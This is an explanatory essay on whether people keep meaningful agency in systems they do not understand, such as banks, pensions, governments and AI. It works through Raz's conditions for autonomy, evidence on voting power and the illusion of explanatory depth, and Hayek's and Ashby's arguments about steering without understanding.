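# Human agency in systems people do not understand, before and after machine intelligence

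## What does it mean to keep meaningful agency in a system one does not understand?

Human agency is the capacity of people to act for their own reasons and so shape their lives and surroundings. Most people now exercise it within markets, states, organisations and bodies of expertise that none of them fully understands or controls. Philosophers, economists and political theorists disagree about how much agency people keep in these systems, and artificial intelligence has sharpened the disagreement. Those who take the continuity view think AI extends a dependence people already live with, so agency changes only in degree. Others take the difference-in-kind view, that AI removes or replaces a condition human agency has always depended on.

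Suppose a forty-year-old nurse has a mortgage, a pension and a vote. She does not know how her bank set its interest rate, what her pension fund owns or how a bill gets through committee, and she could not find out in any detail without giving up nursing. Yet she chose her house, knows what she owes each month, moved her pension when the charges went up, and voted against the government at the last election. She seems to have some agency in these systems without being in charge of them.

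### Agency, autonomy, control and influence

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency broadly, as a bundle of capacities that each come in degrees, including representing one's surroundings, planning and learning. On this account, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has a modest degree of agency. Philosophers more often use the word for intentional action, which they tie closely to acting for a reason. The nurse plainly has agency in both senses, so the dispute is about what makes agency "meaningful".

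The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On one standard view this is a single event, intentional as turning on the light and unintentional as alerting the burglar. People in a complex system (one with many interacting parts, whose joint behaviour nobody can readily predict from knowledge of each part) do a great many things unintentionally in this way. When the nurse pays into her pension, she intends to save for retirement, but she may also be helping, unintentionally, to finance the closure of a factory two hundred miles away. Opacity (the condition of a system whose workings a given person, or every person, cannot follow) leaves her able to act, but a smaller part of what she does is done for a reason.

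Autonomy means directing one's life by aims and judgements that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. Addicted smokers, for example, can be autonomous in general but unable to govern this one habit. Control is the ability to bring a system to a chosen state and keep it there. Influence is weaker, and means affecting an outcome without determining it.

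People often have control, autonomy or influence without having all three. A crane driver following someone else's plan controls the crane, even if she dislikes the building. A prisoner who keeps his beliefs has autonomy in that respect but almost no influence. A newborn baby influences where its parents buy a house, though it has no reasons for preferring one street to another. A voter has influence but should not have control, because the other voters would then have none.

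A person can also get everything she wants and still lack something. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines a person who leads exactly the life she would have chosen, but who had no choice and no control over whether she got it. Anyone who thinks that good outcomes settle the question of agency has to explain why this case seems deficient. Wall argues that living on one's own terms depends partly on what one could have done had one decided differently.

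In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura objected that research had focused almost wholly on individuals, although people often have no direct control over the institutions that affect their daily lives. Definitions on his website distinguish individual agency from proxy agency, in which people influence others who have the means to act for them, and collective agency, in which people pool what they have and act together. Proxy agency involves delegating a judgement or task to another person, institution or machine. The nurse overpays her mortgage by herself, relies on trustees for her pension, and needs several million other people to change a government. Voters in an election can have strong collective agency even though each has only a tiny influence. Buyers and sellers in a housing market can lack it even though each makes choices, because thousands of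 them act for their own reasons and the resulting price may be one that none of them wanted.

Opacity needs a similar division, because an actuary may understand very well what the nurse cannot follow. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, by the economist Brunnermeier (2026), describes a collective understanding in which each person knows only a part, and institutions such as professional bodies, regulators and courts give the others good reason to trust it. People may therefore together understand a system that is opaque to each of them alone.

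Even a system that nobody understands is not always alarming. Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899 although nobody could explain how it worked until 1971. Doctors still had a sound basis for prescribing it, because it had stable effects that trials and observation could establish. Brunnermeier adds that aspirin does not adapt its behaviour to the people studying it.

### What autonomy requires, and four tests

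Joseph Raz gives an influential account of the conditions for autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His ideal is a person who is part author of her own life. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner classifies one of Raz's three conditions as concerning the person, one her context and one her relation to others.

The condition on the person is mental ability. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, lists rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. The condition on the person's context is an adequate range of options, which Raz illustrates with two people who lack it. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about staying alive. An adequate range includes both large and small choices, has enough variety to exercise a person's capacities, and lets the person make some decisions for reasons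 other than survival.

The remaining condition is independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation, both of which subject one person's will to another's. It is separate from having options, because a manipulator can invade someone's autonomy without removing any options. Two people may face identical choices, one because somebody arranged it and the other because of natural conditions. As Burra reads Raz, only the first case always invades autonomy. Wall thinks philosophers make too much of that contrast, and points out that the man in the pit cannot lead his life on his own terms even if nobody pushed him.

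None of these conditions requires a person to understand the institutions she lives under. Some of her options would not exist without those institutions. Burra notes that someone can design buildings regularly without being an architect, because the profession depends on social recognition. A mortgage depends on social recognition too. So on Raz's account, the nurse's ignorance of banking does not by itself count against her autonomy, and the bank helped give her the choice of a house.

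Ignorance can still make a choice meaningless. Wall considers someone who deliberates carefully among several options, only one of which was ever available. A saver who picks between two pension funds that hold the same shares is in a similar position. Meaningful agency therefore requires at least enough understanding to tell real options from imaginary ones. Raz's conditions also do not address how shared rules are made. Burra reports that for Raz the symbolic importance of a right to vote may vary from country to country, so a general claim to a say in common rules needs support from outside Raz's account.

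In *Democratic control*, the political philosopher Pettit (2013) argues that people control a state only insofar as they have an influence on it that is individualised, unconditioned and efficacious, and that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. This is looser than control as defined above, since no citizen can put the state into a condition of her choosing. The relevant point here is that influence must have a direction, because a crowd that jostles a minister's car influences its course without having any say in where it goes.

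Put together, Raz's conditions and the idea of a say over shared rules yield four tests of meaningful agency.

1. **Ends of one's own.** The person pursues aims that she can recognise as hers, and nobody has planted them by manipulation. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, draw the relevant line for machines, between autonomy in the means to a given goal and autonomy in setting goals. Someone with wide discretion over means and none over ends fails this test. The ends need not be admirable. Raz held that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong.

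2. **Enough local understanding to choose.** Brunnermeier ties understanding to a question: a person understands something, for that question, if deeper correct detail would not change the answer. To know whether she could pay at a rate two points higher, the nurse needs her loan terms and her payslip, and a theory of bond markets would add nothing. Whether the rate will in fact rise is another matter, and there she may have to trust somebody. The awkward part is that new detail can refute an understanding of this kind but nothing can finally confirm it, so she may feel that she knows enough and be wrong.

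3. **The ability to correct or leave.** She can get a mistake put right, or take her business or her life elsewhere. This does not rule out binding commitments, and a twenty-five-year loan is one. Wall argues that autonomous people must be free to bind themselves, but that a life is not autonomous merely because someone once chose to enter it. She has to go on making decisions, which limits how much she can sign away. Correcting and leaving can stand in for each other up to a point. Few people can easily leave their country, so appeals and elections count for more there than they do with a bank.

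4. **A share in changing the rules.** She has some part, usually with others, in altering the terms on which everyone chooses. A tenant who can always move to another landlord passes the test of leaving and fails this one if landlords alone write the law of tenancy.

The four tests are a working checklist for making claims about lost or surviving agency specific enough to check. Neither Raz nor Pettit proposed them as a set, they overlap, and a person can pass each to a greater or lesser extent. The nurse does well on ends, passably on local understanding and on leaving her bank, and rather poorly on changing the rules, where she can do little except with other people.

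### The continuity argument

With these terms in hand, the case for thinking that AI leaves human agency standing is short.

1. People already depend on systems they neither understand nor control.
2. They have agency all the same.
3. AI is one more such system.
4. So people can depend on AI and keep their agency.

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist Runciman (2023) gives the fullest version of the comparison between thinking machines and older institutions. "We have lived this story before", he writes, with states and corporations, which he regards as artificial agents that people built for their own convenience and came to rely on. He thinks these older creations could still destroy their makers, so he doesn't treat the precedent as a guarantee of safety. He also concedes that states and corporations have never been entirely separate from the people who make them up, and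 that thinking machines may change that.

One objection to the claim that people neither understand nor control the systems they depend on is that it applies to individuals but not to people collectively. In Brunnermeier's view of the world before AI, nobody understands the whole, but somebody understands each part, and somebody can notice when a part goes wrong. If so, the precedent shows that people can keep agency in systems they don't individually understand, but it doesn't show whether they can keep it in systems that nobody understands, even in part.

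A more pessimistic critic denies that people have agency in systems they do not understand. Whether the critic is right depends largely on how much agency requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on autonomy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which few or no people may ever reach. Any plausible notion of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, so if agency means only that, the premise that people have it needs little argument. But the conclusion is then limited, since a person could keep her standing as a responsible adult and lose most of her say over her work, her savings and her government. Some philosophers also require that a person be free of constraint by others when she forms her desires and plans. Many people fell short of that standard long before AI, which can only take away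 the autonomy they still had.

The most criticized premise is that AI is one more such system. Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman* calls Runciman's comparison of AI to states and corporations ill-fitting, because states and corporations consist of human beings and cannot exist apart from them, whereas AI increasingly can. Brunnermeier rejects the premise for a different reason. An ordinary expert knows more than the client but shares a language with her, so the client can question, monitor and sue the expert. With AI agents, he fears "asymmetric understanding", in which the machine can anticipate how people will respond while people systematically misread the machine. He offers this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh such risks.

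Even if AI is one more system that people do not understand, it does not follow that they can depend on it and keep meaningful agency. That would also require that whatever protected their agency under the older systems will still be in place, and that dependence does not accumulate from one system to the next. Either assumption could be false. The nurse, for instance, may be protected partly because her government and employer need her work, and a critic can accept every premise while doubting that they will continue to need it.

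### When a change of degree becomes a change in kind

Calling a change one "in kind" can be mere emphasis, so the claim needs a criterion. A change in human agency qualifies if people can no longer meet some condition of agency, however hard they try, or if a new sort of relation replaces the old one, even if daily life looks much the same. The change must also affect people in general, or some large class of them, because a prisoner's loss of the ability to leave does not change the nature of human agency.

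*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. Eventually it reaches a tipping point after which deciding for oneself no longer makes sense, because it only brings worse results. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement that puts someone who cannot look after her own interests under a guardian. A client who follows her adviser's every recommendation is still a client because she can dismiss him, while a ward cannot dismiss her guardian, however wise and kind he is.

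Krook's tipping point does not by itself make people wards. People who follow a doctor's advice because their own guesses would be worse are not wards, and neither are people who follow a machine for that reason. Krook also argues that institutions will come to resist human decisions and that people who stop deciding will lose the skill, and his conclusion depends on both claims. Institutional resistance would prevent people from correcting the system or leaving it, and losing the skill would weaken the mental abilities on Raz's list.

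This criterion does not require a sudden break. An ordinary person could lose her options one at a time, starting with the least important. No single loss need matter much, yet by the end she is in Raz's pit and no longer meets the condition of adequate options, which she once met comfortably. A large enough change of degree can therefore cross a line, and people may have trouble saying afterwards when they crossed it. This means that evidence of gradual change from AI so far supports the continuity view less than it seems to. Defenders of the difference-in-kind view, in turn, have to name the condition that people will no longer be able to meet, or the relation that will have changed, and show that older systems had left it intact.

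## How much do people understand and influence the systems they live in now?

The continuity argument starts from the premise that people already depend on systems they neither understand nor control. The sociologist Max Weber (1917) gave an early example in his lecture *Science as a Vocation*. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what sets the car in motion, and he does not need to know, because he can count on the car's behaviour and plan around it. Weber thought that a "savage", in the vocabulary of the time, knew incomparably more about his own tools.

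Weber thought modern people instead know or believe that they could find out how things work if they wanted to. That belief is better justified for streetcars than for economies. A passenger can ask several physicists about electric motors and get roughly the same account from each. But Weber bet that if there were any economists in his lecture audience, almost every one would have a different explanation of why money buys more at some times than at others.

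### Relative ignorance and hidden complexity

Nobody can learn how everything works, even if they could learn how any one thing does. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, defined relative ignorance as the amount of available knowledge that a person or group does not understand. If available knowledge doubles while a person's own knowledge grows by half, that person knows more than before but is relatively more ignorant. The novelist Arthur Koestler had complained of the "urban barbarian", who uses taps, switches and central heating but refuses to take an interest in the principles behind them. Winner accepted the description but didn't blame people for it, since nobody has time to learn more than a small part of what they would need to know to understand their surroundings.

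Relative ignorance matters for agency, though, only when the missing knowledge concerns something a person depends on and would change what she does. A new discovery about beetles makes almost everyone relatively more ignorant but leaves their lives unchanged.

Winner more usefully distinguishes manifest from concealed complexity. Manifest social complexity arises when a society has so many specialised, interconnected parts that nobody comprehends the whole, though people still make the connections openly, face to face or on paper. With concealed electronic complexity, machines make the connections out of public view. Winner's examples included banking and travel reservations. A travel agent who telephoned the airline, waited for an answer and wrote out a ticket had to attend to every step, and a customer could watch her do it. A reservation computer makes the connections without either of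 them having to follow the steps.

Engineers understood the reservation computer, perhaps better than anyone had understood the old paperwork. But customers could no longer glimpse how the parts of the system fitted together, and there was no longer a clerk at each step who might notice that a booking made no sense.

Winner looked for intellectual tools that might reunite the fragments of knowledge, and found none. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped that a general systems theory, with laws for systems of every kind, would let physicists, biologists and social scientists understand one another again. He later complained that it had become another academic specialty.

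Winner concluded that people take most of their surroundings on faith, and that their way of understanding them is "basically religious rather than scientific". This goes too far, because streetcar passengers have long experience of streetcars running, much as doctors had long experience of aspirin working before they knew how it worked. Such experience helps least when a system does something new, as in a financial crisis.

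### What people think they understand

Surveys suggest that many people lack even basic knowledge of the systems that worry them. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, collected some American examples. In one 2009 survey, nearly 40 per cent of respondents could not name a fossil fuel, although 89 per cent worried about rising fuel costs. In another that year, during a recession that subprime mortgages had helped to cause, 54 per cent of adults did not know what a subprime mortgage was.

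People also tend to think they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then explained step by step how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation before rating their understanding again.

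Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so a general tendency to boast doesn't fully explain the result. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024), Körner, Schütz and Petersen found the illusion again for everyday devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

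It is less clear what the fall in ratings means. Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that trying to explain one thing exposes the illusion about unrelated things too. Someone who has struggled to explain a zip may therefore lower her rating for a speedometer without having found a specific gap in her knowledge of speedometers. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers another explanation, that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves.

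If that is right, the illusion damages agency less than it seems to, because operating knowledge is enough for many choices, including the nurse's mortgage. But people may not notice when a decision requires more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily look up. Weber's passenger, who believes he could find out how the streetcar works, may feel that he more or less knows already.

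Experts share some of these failings. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as wifi. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and reports the view that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science succeeds anyway because of how scientists learn to draw on understanding they don't have.

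### What people do when they notice their ignorance

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people's political opinions become more moderate when they discover how little they understand. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then tried to explain how two of them worked. Average ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among participants who gave their opinions both before and after, the average distance from the neutral midpoint also fell, from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3. Opinions did not become more moderate among other people who were asked to list reasons for their opinions instead of explaining how the policies worked.

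The effect on opinions has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications of the later experiments, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, compared with the 112 analysed in the original second experiment. As in the original work, explaining a policy made people feel that they understood it less, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found more extreme positions among people who had put their understanding into words, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their study as another failure. It seems that people can learn that they do not understand a policy and still support or oppose it just as strongly.

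Shepherd and Kay proposed that people who feel unable to understand an issue also feel dependent on the government to handle it. In their account, doubting something one depends on is uncomfortable, so these people come to trust the government more and then avoid information that might upset that trust.

The simplest of their five studies gave 48 Canadian students either a plain or a jargon-filled description of two experimental energy technologies. Students who read the jargon trusted the government more to manage the technologies, averaging 6.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.39 for those who read the plain description. This is strange, because a more complicated technology is, if anything, harder for a government to manage well.

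Another study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians in 2010, as their country was coming through a recession. Some read that the economy was fairly straightforward, and others that it was a complex, nonlinear system. Participants then ticked which of 18 things they might do to get through the recession, such as growing food or shopping at thrift stores. Those who had read the complex description ticked about five on average, compared with about seven for the rest. They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were keener to avoid news about the economy.

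Two studies found that whether people avoided information about a complex issue depended on how urgent the problem was or how directly it affected them. In a study of 163 Americans, those who found energy policy complex were more inclined to avoid bad news about oil supplies if they had read that 40 years of oil remained. The link was weak and not statistically significant among those who had read that 240 years remained. In another study, of 197 Americans, a complex account of the economy made people whom the recession had hit directly less willing to read negative or vaguely titled articles, though it did not put them off cheerful ones. It made people less affected by the recession more willing to read the negative articles.

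These studies deserve some of the caution that Fernbach's now get. Three of the five had fewer than sixty participants, and several of the main results barely reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. If Shepherd and Kay are nonetheless right, not understanding a problem also reduces people's influence over it, because citizens who avoid learning about it are unlikely to notice when the government handles it badly.

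### How much one vote counts

Influence is easiest to measure in elections, where the rules define exactly how each person's action contributes to the result. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used forecasts from state polls a week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. A vote is decisive only if the voter's state is necessary for a win in the electoral college and the other votes in that state are tied, so the researchers multiplied the probability that the state would be necessary by the probability of a tie there if it was.

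An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of one vote deciding a presidential election is so small. Suppose a million people vote in a state, and the forecast is that one candidate is equally likely to get any total between 450,000 and 550,000. Only one of those roughly 100,000 totals is an exact tie, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000. If the chance that the state's electoral votes decide the election is 1 in 100, a voter there has about a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing the president.

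That is about what Gelman and colleagues found for New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter. The national average was 1 in 60 million. Before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) told voters in states such as Maryland and Oklahoma that their votes would make no difference in the electoral college. He still recommended voting there, because a vote adds to the national margin, which can affect how legitimate a president seems and how strong a mandate he or she can claim.

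A tiny chance of deciding something very large may also be worth having. If the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $100, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election has an expected benefit of $500. Almost all of that benefit goes to other people, so the case for voting is stronger for a public-spirited person than for a selfish one.

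The fact that no single voter changed the result of an election does not mean that the voters together did not decide it. Suppose a candidate wins by 600,000 votes to 400,000. Any one of her supporters could have stayed at home without changing the result, but if 250,000 of them had done so, she would have lost.

Voters' chances of being decisive do not have to add up to 1. People easily get this wrong because they picture each of a million voters as holding a millionth of the result. About 131 million people voted in 2008, and 131 million chances of 1 in 60 million add up to about 2. This is the average number of decisive voters expected over many such elections. Nearly all of those elections would have none, but in a very rare one, with an exact tie in a necessary state, every voter in that state would be decisive at once.

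A group can use its collective influence only if something leads its members to act together. The 250,000 supporters can change the result only if enough of them have a reason to stay at home at the same election, and a scandal, a party or a newspaper may give them one. Elections make this easier by putting the same few choices to everyone on the same day and counting the answers. A quarter of a million savers who dislike what their pension funds own have no set day on which they can all register their objections.

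### Whether voters get the policies they want

People can choose who governs them and still have little influence over policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they checked whether the government made the change within four years and compared the outcome with what middle-income people, affluent people and powerful interest groups wanted. The government was more likely to make a change when more middle-income people favoured it, but middle-income people appeared to have almost no independent influence once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups.

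Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income Americans got theirs 47 per cent of the time.

This is a serious objection to the popular reading of Gilens and Page, that ordinary Americans hardly ever get what they want, but it is less damaging to their claim about influence. Middle-income voters could get their way without having any influence if the government listens only to the rich and the rich happen to agree with them. They would then be like the person Wall imagines, who gets the life she wants without controlling it.

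But the same overlap also makes the near-zero estimate fragile, because when two groups want nearly the same things, few cases can show whose wishes made the difference. The nearly even split on the 185 disputed questions does not settle the matter either, because a group that opposes a change wins whenever policy stays the same, which happens fairly often in Washington. The evidence is consistent with a government that somewhat favours the affluent, but it does not show that ordinary voters have no influence on policy.

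People's own impressions of their influence are more pessimistic. In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 30 countries, and about 30 per cent felt that their political system let people like them have a say in what the government does. Of those who felt they had a say, 69 per cent trusted their national government, compared with 22 per cent of those who felt they had none. This is in slight tension with Shepherd and Kay's finding that participants trusted the government more when they felt helpless. People may well defer to the government when they feel an issue is too hard for them to understand, but become suspicious of it when they feel nobody is listening. The survey cannot show whether feeling unheard causes distrust, since people who already distrust a government may conclude from its conduct that they have no say.

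Even when ordinary people have little control over a system, the people at the top may not have much either. Winner retells an episode from August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm had doubts after ordering the mobilisation that sent the German army west. He told his chief of staff, Moltke, to halt the advance. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the railway timetables for millions of men had taken a year to prepare. The historian Barbara Tuchman cites evidence that it could have been done. The Kaiser had the authority to stop the plan but did not know enough about it to overrule his general.

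Individuals therefore already understand little of the systems they live in and have little influence over them, so the continuity argument's first premise holds. Its claim that people have agency anyway depends heavily on what they can do together. Voters do remove governments, but researchers disagree about how far collective influence extends to policy, and most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

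## Can people steer what they do not understand?

The Kaiser did not know enough about railway timetables to stop his own army, which suggests that people can steer only what they understand. The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the best-known argument that people can manage without such understanding, at least in a market. Some results in control theory, the study of how to keep a system in a desired state, seem to suggest that steering a system does require understanding it.

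### Hayek's tin

Hayek asks the reader to imagine that tin has become scarcer. A mine may have closed, or somebody may have found a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises and people who use tin economise on it. A canning firm might switch to glass jars, which makes glass more expensive, so a jam maker who has never bought tin starts looking for cheaper jars. Hayek thought perhaps a handful of people would know the original cause, while tens of thousands of others used less tin without anyone ordering them to.

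Hayek wanted to leave economic decisions to the person on the spot, even if someone else knows the cause, because such decisions depend on local knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers have empty space this week, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that will soon be gone. Such knowledge rarely gets into statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A planning board that worked from statistics would therefore miss much of what it needed. The person on the spot knows the local facts but also needs a summary of what is happening elsewhere. Prices provide that summary, and Hayek compared producers who watch them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

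So Hayek thought that people benefit from not having to understand the whole system. If they had to understand the tin trade before they could respond to a shortage, they could do only as much as one mind can follow. Prices let them use knowledge that they do not have themselves. Hayek quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilisation advances when people can do more of the important things "without thinking about them". Hayek put language in the same class as prices. It is a good example, because someone who had to work out the grammar of every sentence could say very little.

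Hayek did not think the adjustments were perfect, and accepted that prices do this job less well as they become more rigid. A price leaves out most of what caused it. The canning firm can economise equally well whether tin became more expensive because a factory opened or because a mine collapsed on its workers, and a buyer who would care about the miners cannot learn about them from the price. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways of coping with a complex world by simplifying it, and adds that they often seem monstrous to the people who suffer under them.

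Hayek's argument is also more about acting within a market than about steering it. The firm controls its own purchases, but nobody in his example decides how much tin the world should use, and Hayek regarded that as an advantage. Prices give people some of the local understanding they need to choose, but little help if they want to change the law on mining.

### How many responses a regulator needs

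The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied how an animal or a machine keeps something important, such as its temperature, within limits despite outside disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he treated this as a game in which two players choose a cell from a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so using the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

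Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. Any given outcome can appear only once in each column, so it appears at most three times in the whole table. The regulator can therefore bring at most 3 of the 12 disturbances to that outcome, and even with perfect play at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes remain. Reducing them to one would take at least 12 responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If variety (V) is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes a subtraction:

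V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the example comes to about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

No invention can get round the law, because it is a fact about what can fit in a table. But its assumption that each disturbance needs a different response often fails in ordinary life. Ashby describes a butler who has only whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar and does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Two of the guests drink sherry, so he can satisfy any of the three with just gin and sherry. Another way to manage with fewer responses is protection that works against many disturbances at once, like a tortoise's shell. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for this buffering in its version of the formula. Six months' savings would give the nurse similar protection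 if her boiler broke or her mortgage rate went up.

The law gives Hayek some support. A planning board with a few instruments cannot match the variety of troubles in a whole economy, whereas tens of thousands of tin users can together respond in a great many ways. Ashby applied the law to dictators. He reckoned that Hitler, as a regulator, had the power of exactly one man, although people commonly said he had total control over Germany. Ashby added that this claim had yet to be tested and that its main virtue for the moment was its exactness.

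If a country may face 12 kinds of trouble and its voters can choose only between two fixed programmes, their choice cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below six. In practice, voters elect a government that can respond in many ways between elections. Ashby showed that this kind of arrangement can work in principle. If a regulator can hold an outcome at any chosen value despite disturbances, whoever chooses that value controls the outcome completely, without having to know what the disturbances are. Real governments regulate far less well than this, and voters do not agree on a target, but Ashby's result does show that people can control something without understanding it if someone else regulates it well.

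Ashby also noticed that good regulation keeps people ignorant. Passengers with a good pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside, and a skilled provider can bring a family through hard times without the family realising that anything was unusual. Some of people's ignorance about banks and power stations may likewise be a sign that somebody is doing a good job. But passengers who felt nothing cannot judge how close they came to crashing.

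### Must a regulator be a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) sets out to prove that making a model is a necessary part of regulation, not just one useful method. If the title is right, somebody has to understand the system.

They count regulation as successful when entropy, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, is as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system, so a function *h* maps the set of states S to the set of responses R.

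The proof is fairly short. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another to the same state. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes less spread out by always choosing, in that state, the response whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not the most successful regulator. If they lead to the same outcome, varying the response achieves nothing, and the simplest regulator always gives the same response to that state.

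"Model" here means only something whose response depends in a fixed way on the state of a system. A thermostat is a model of a room in this sense if it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The canning firm also counts as a model if it reliably buys less tin when tin is scarce, even if nobody there knows why it is scarce. The theorem therefore does not contradict Hayek, although its title seems to.

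Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary in mathematics. A regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model of a very complicated system, and the proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that some regulators do just as well without being models, though these are unnecessarily complex. Their definition of success is also odd, since a heating system that kept a house at exactly 45°C would get a perfect score.

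Both critics then prove a result closer to the original idea. Virgo and colleagues show that if a system keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model of anything. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, and another observer might attribute different ones.

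Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Roughly, these are that the regulator receives some information early, must keep as little of it as possible, and finds out only later which of many problems it must solve. If the possible problems are varied enough, an ideal regulator has to keep the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the states the system may be in. The canning firm has one problem, how much tin to buy, so it needs to know only the price. A parliament writing a banking law is much closer to Wentworth's regulator, because it does not know which crisis the law will have to address. This suggests that people need more understanding to make rules in advance than to respond to events.

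### Steering by results

People who understand little about a system can still respond to its results. In Ashby's example, a water bath's thermostat cannot detect that someone is bringing a cold flask, so it turns up the heat only after the water begins to cool. Voters do much the same when they dismiss a government after a few bad years, as do customers who stop going to a shop that sold them a bad coat. They do not need to know what went wrong in the cabinet or the factory.

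This sort of regulation can never be perfect, because the regulator responds to a disturbance only through its effects. If the thermostat kept the water at exactly the same temperature, it would have nothing to respond to. Conant and Ashby called the method primitive and preferred regulation that responds to causes. A cow, for example, senses cold air on its skin and produces more heat before its blood has cooled. But in his earlier book, Ashby pointed out that responding to errors often works well enough. An animal can pass through many degrees of thirst before it dies, so it has time to respond to small errors before they become fatal.

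Slow feedback removes much of this advantage. Suppose a saver invests a lump sum in an expensive fund that grows by 4 per cent a year, when a cheap one would grow by 5 per cent. After one year she is about 1 per cent worse off, which she could easily blame on bad luck. After forty years she is about 32 per cent worse off and too old to start again. The nurse did better because she moved her pension in response to higher charges, without waiting to see their effect, but she could do this only because she had found out about the charges.

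Irreversible harm is worse because people may have no small error to learn from, or no way to recover from a large one. Voters can dismiss a government that let a fishery collapse, but the fish may not return. Customers can also stop buying a medicine that has killed people, but only after those deaths.

Feedback is also useless to people who have nothing to switch to. If Ashby's regulator has only one response, 12 disturbances produce 12 outcomes, just as they would without the regulator. Similarly, a household with a single water company can complain but cannot switch to another. Voters choosing between two parties with the same policy on banks also have only one response on that issue.

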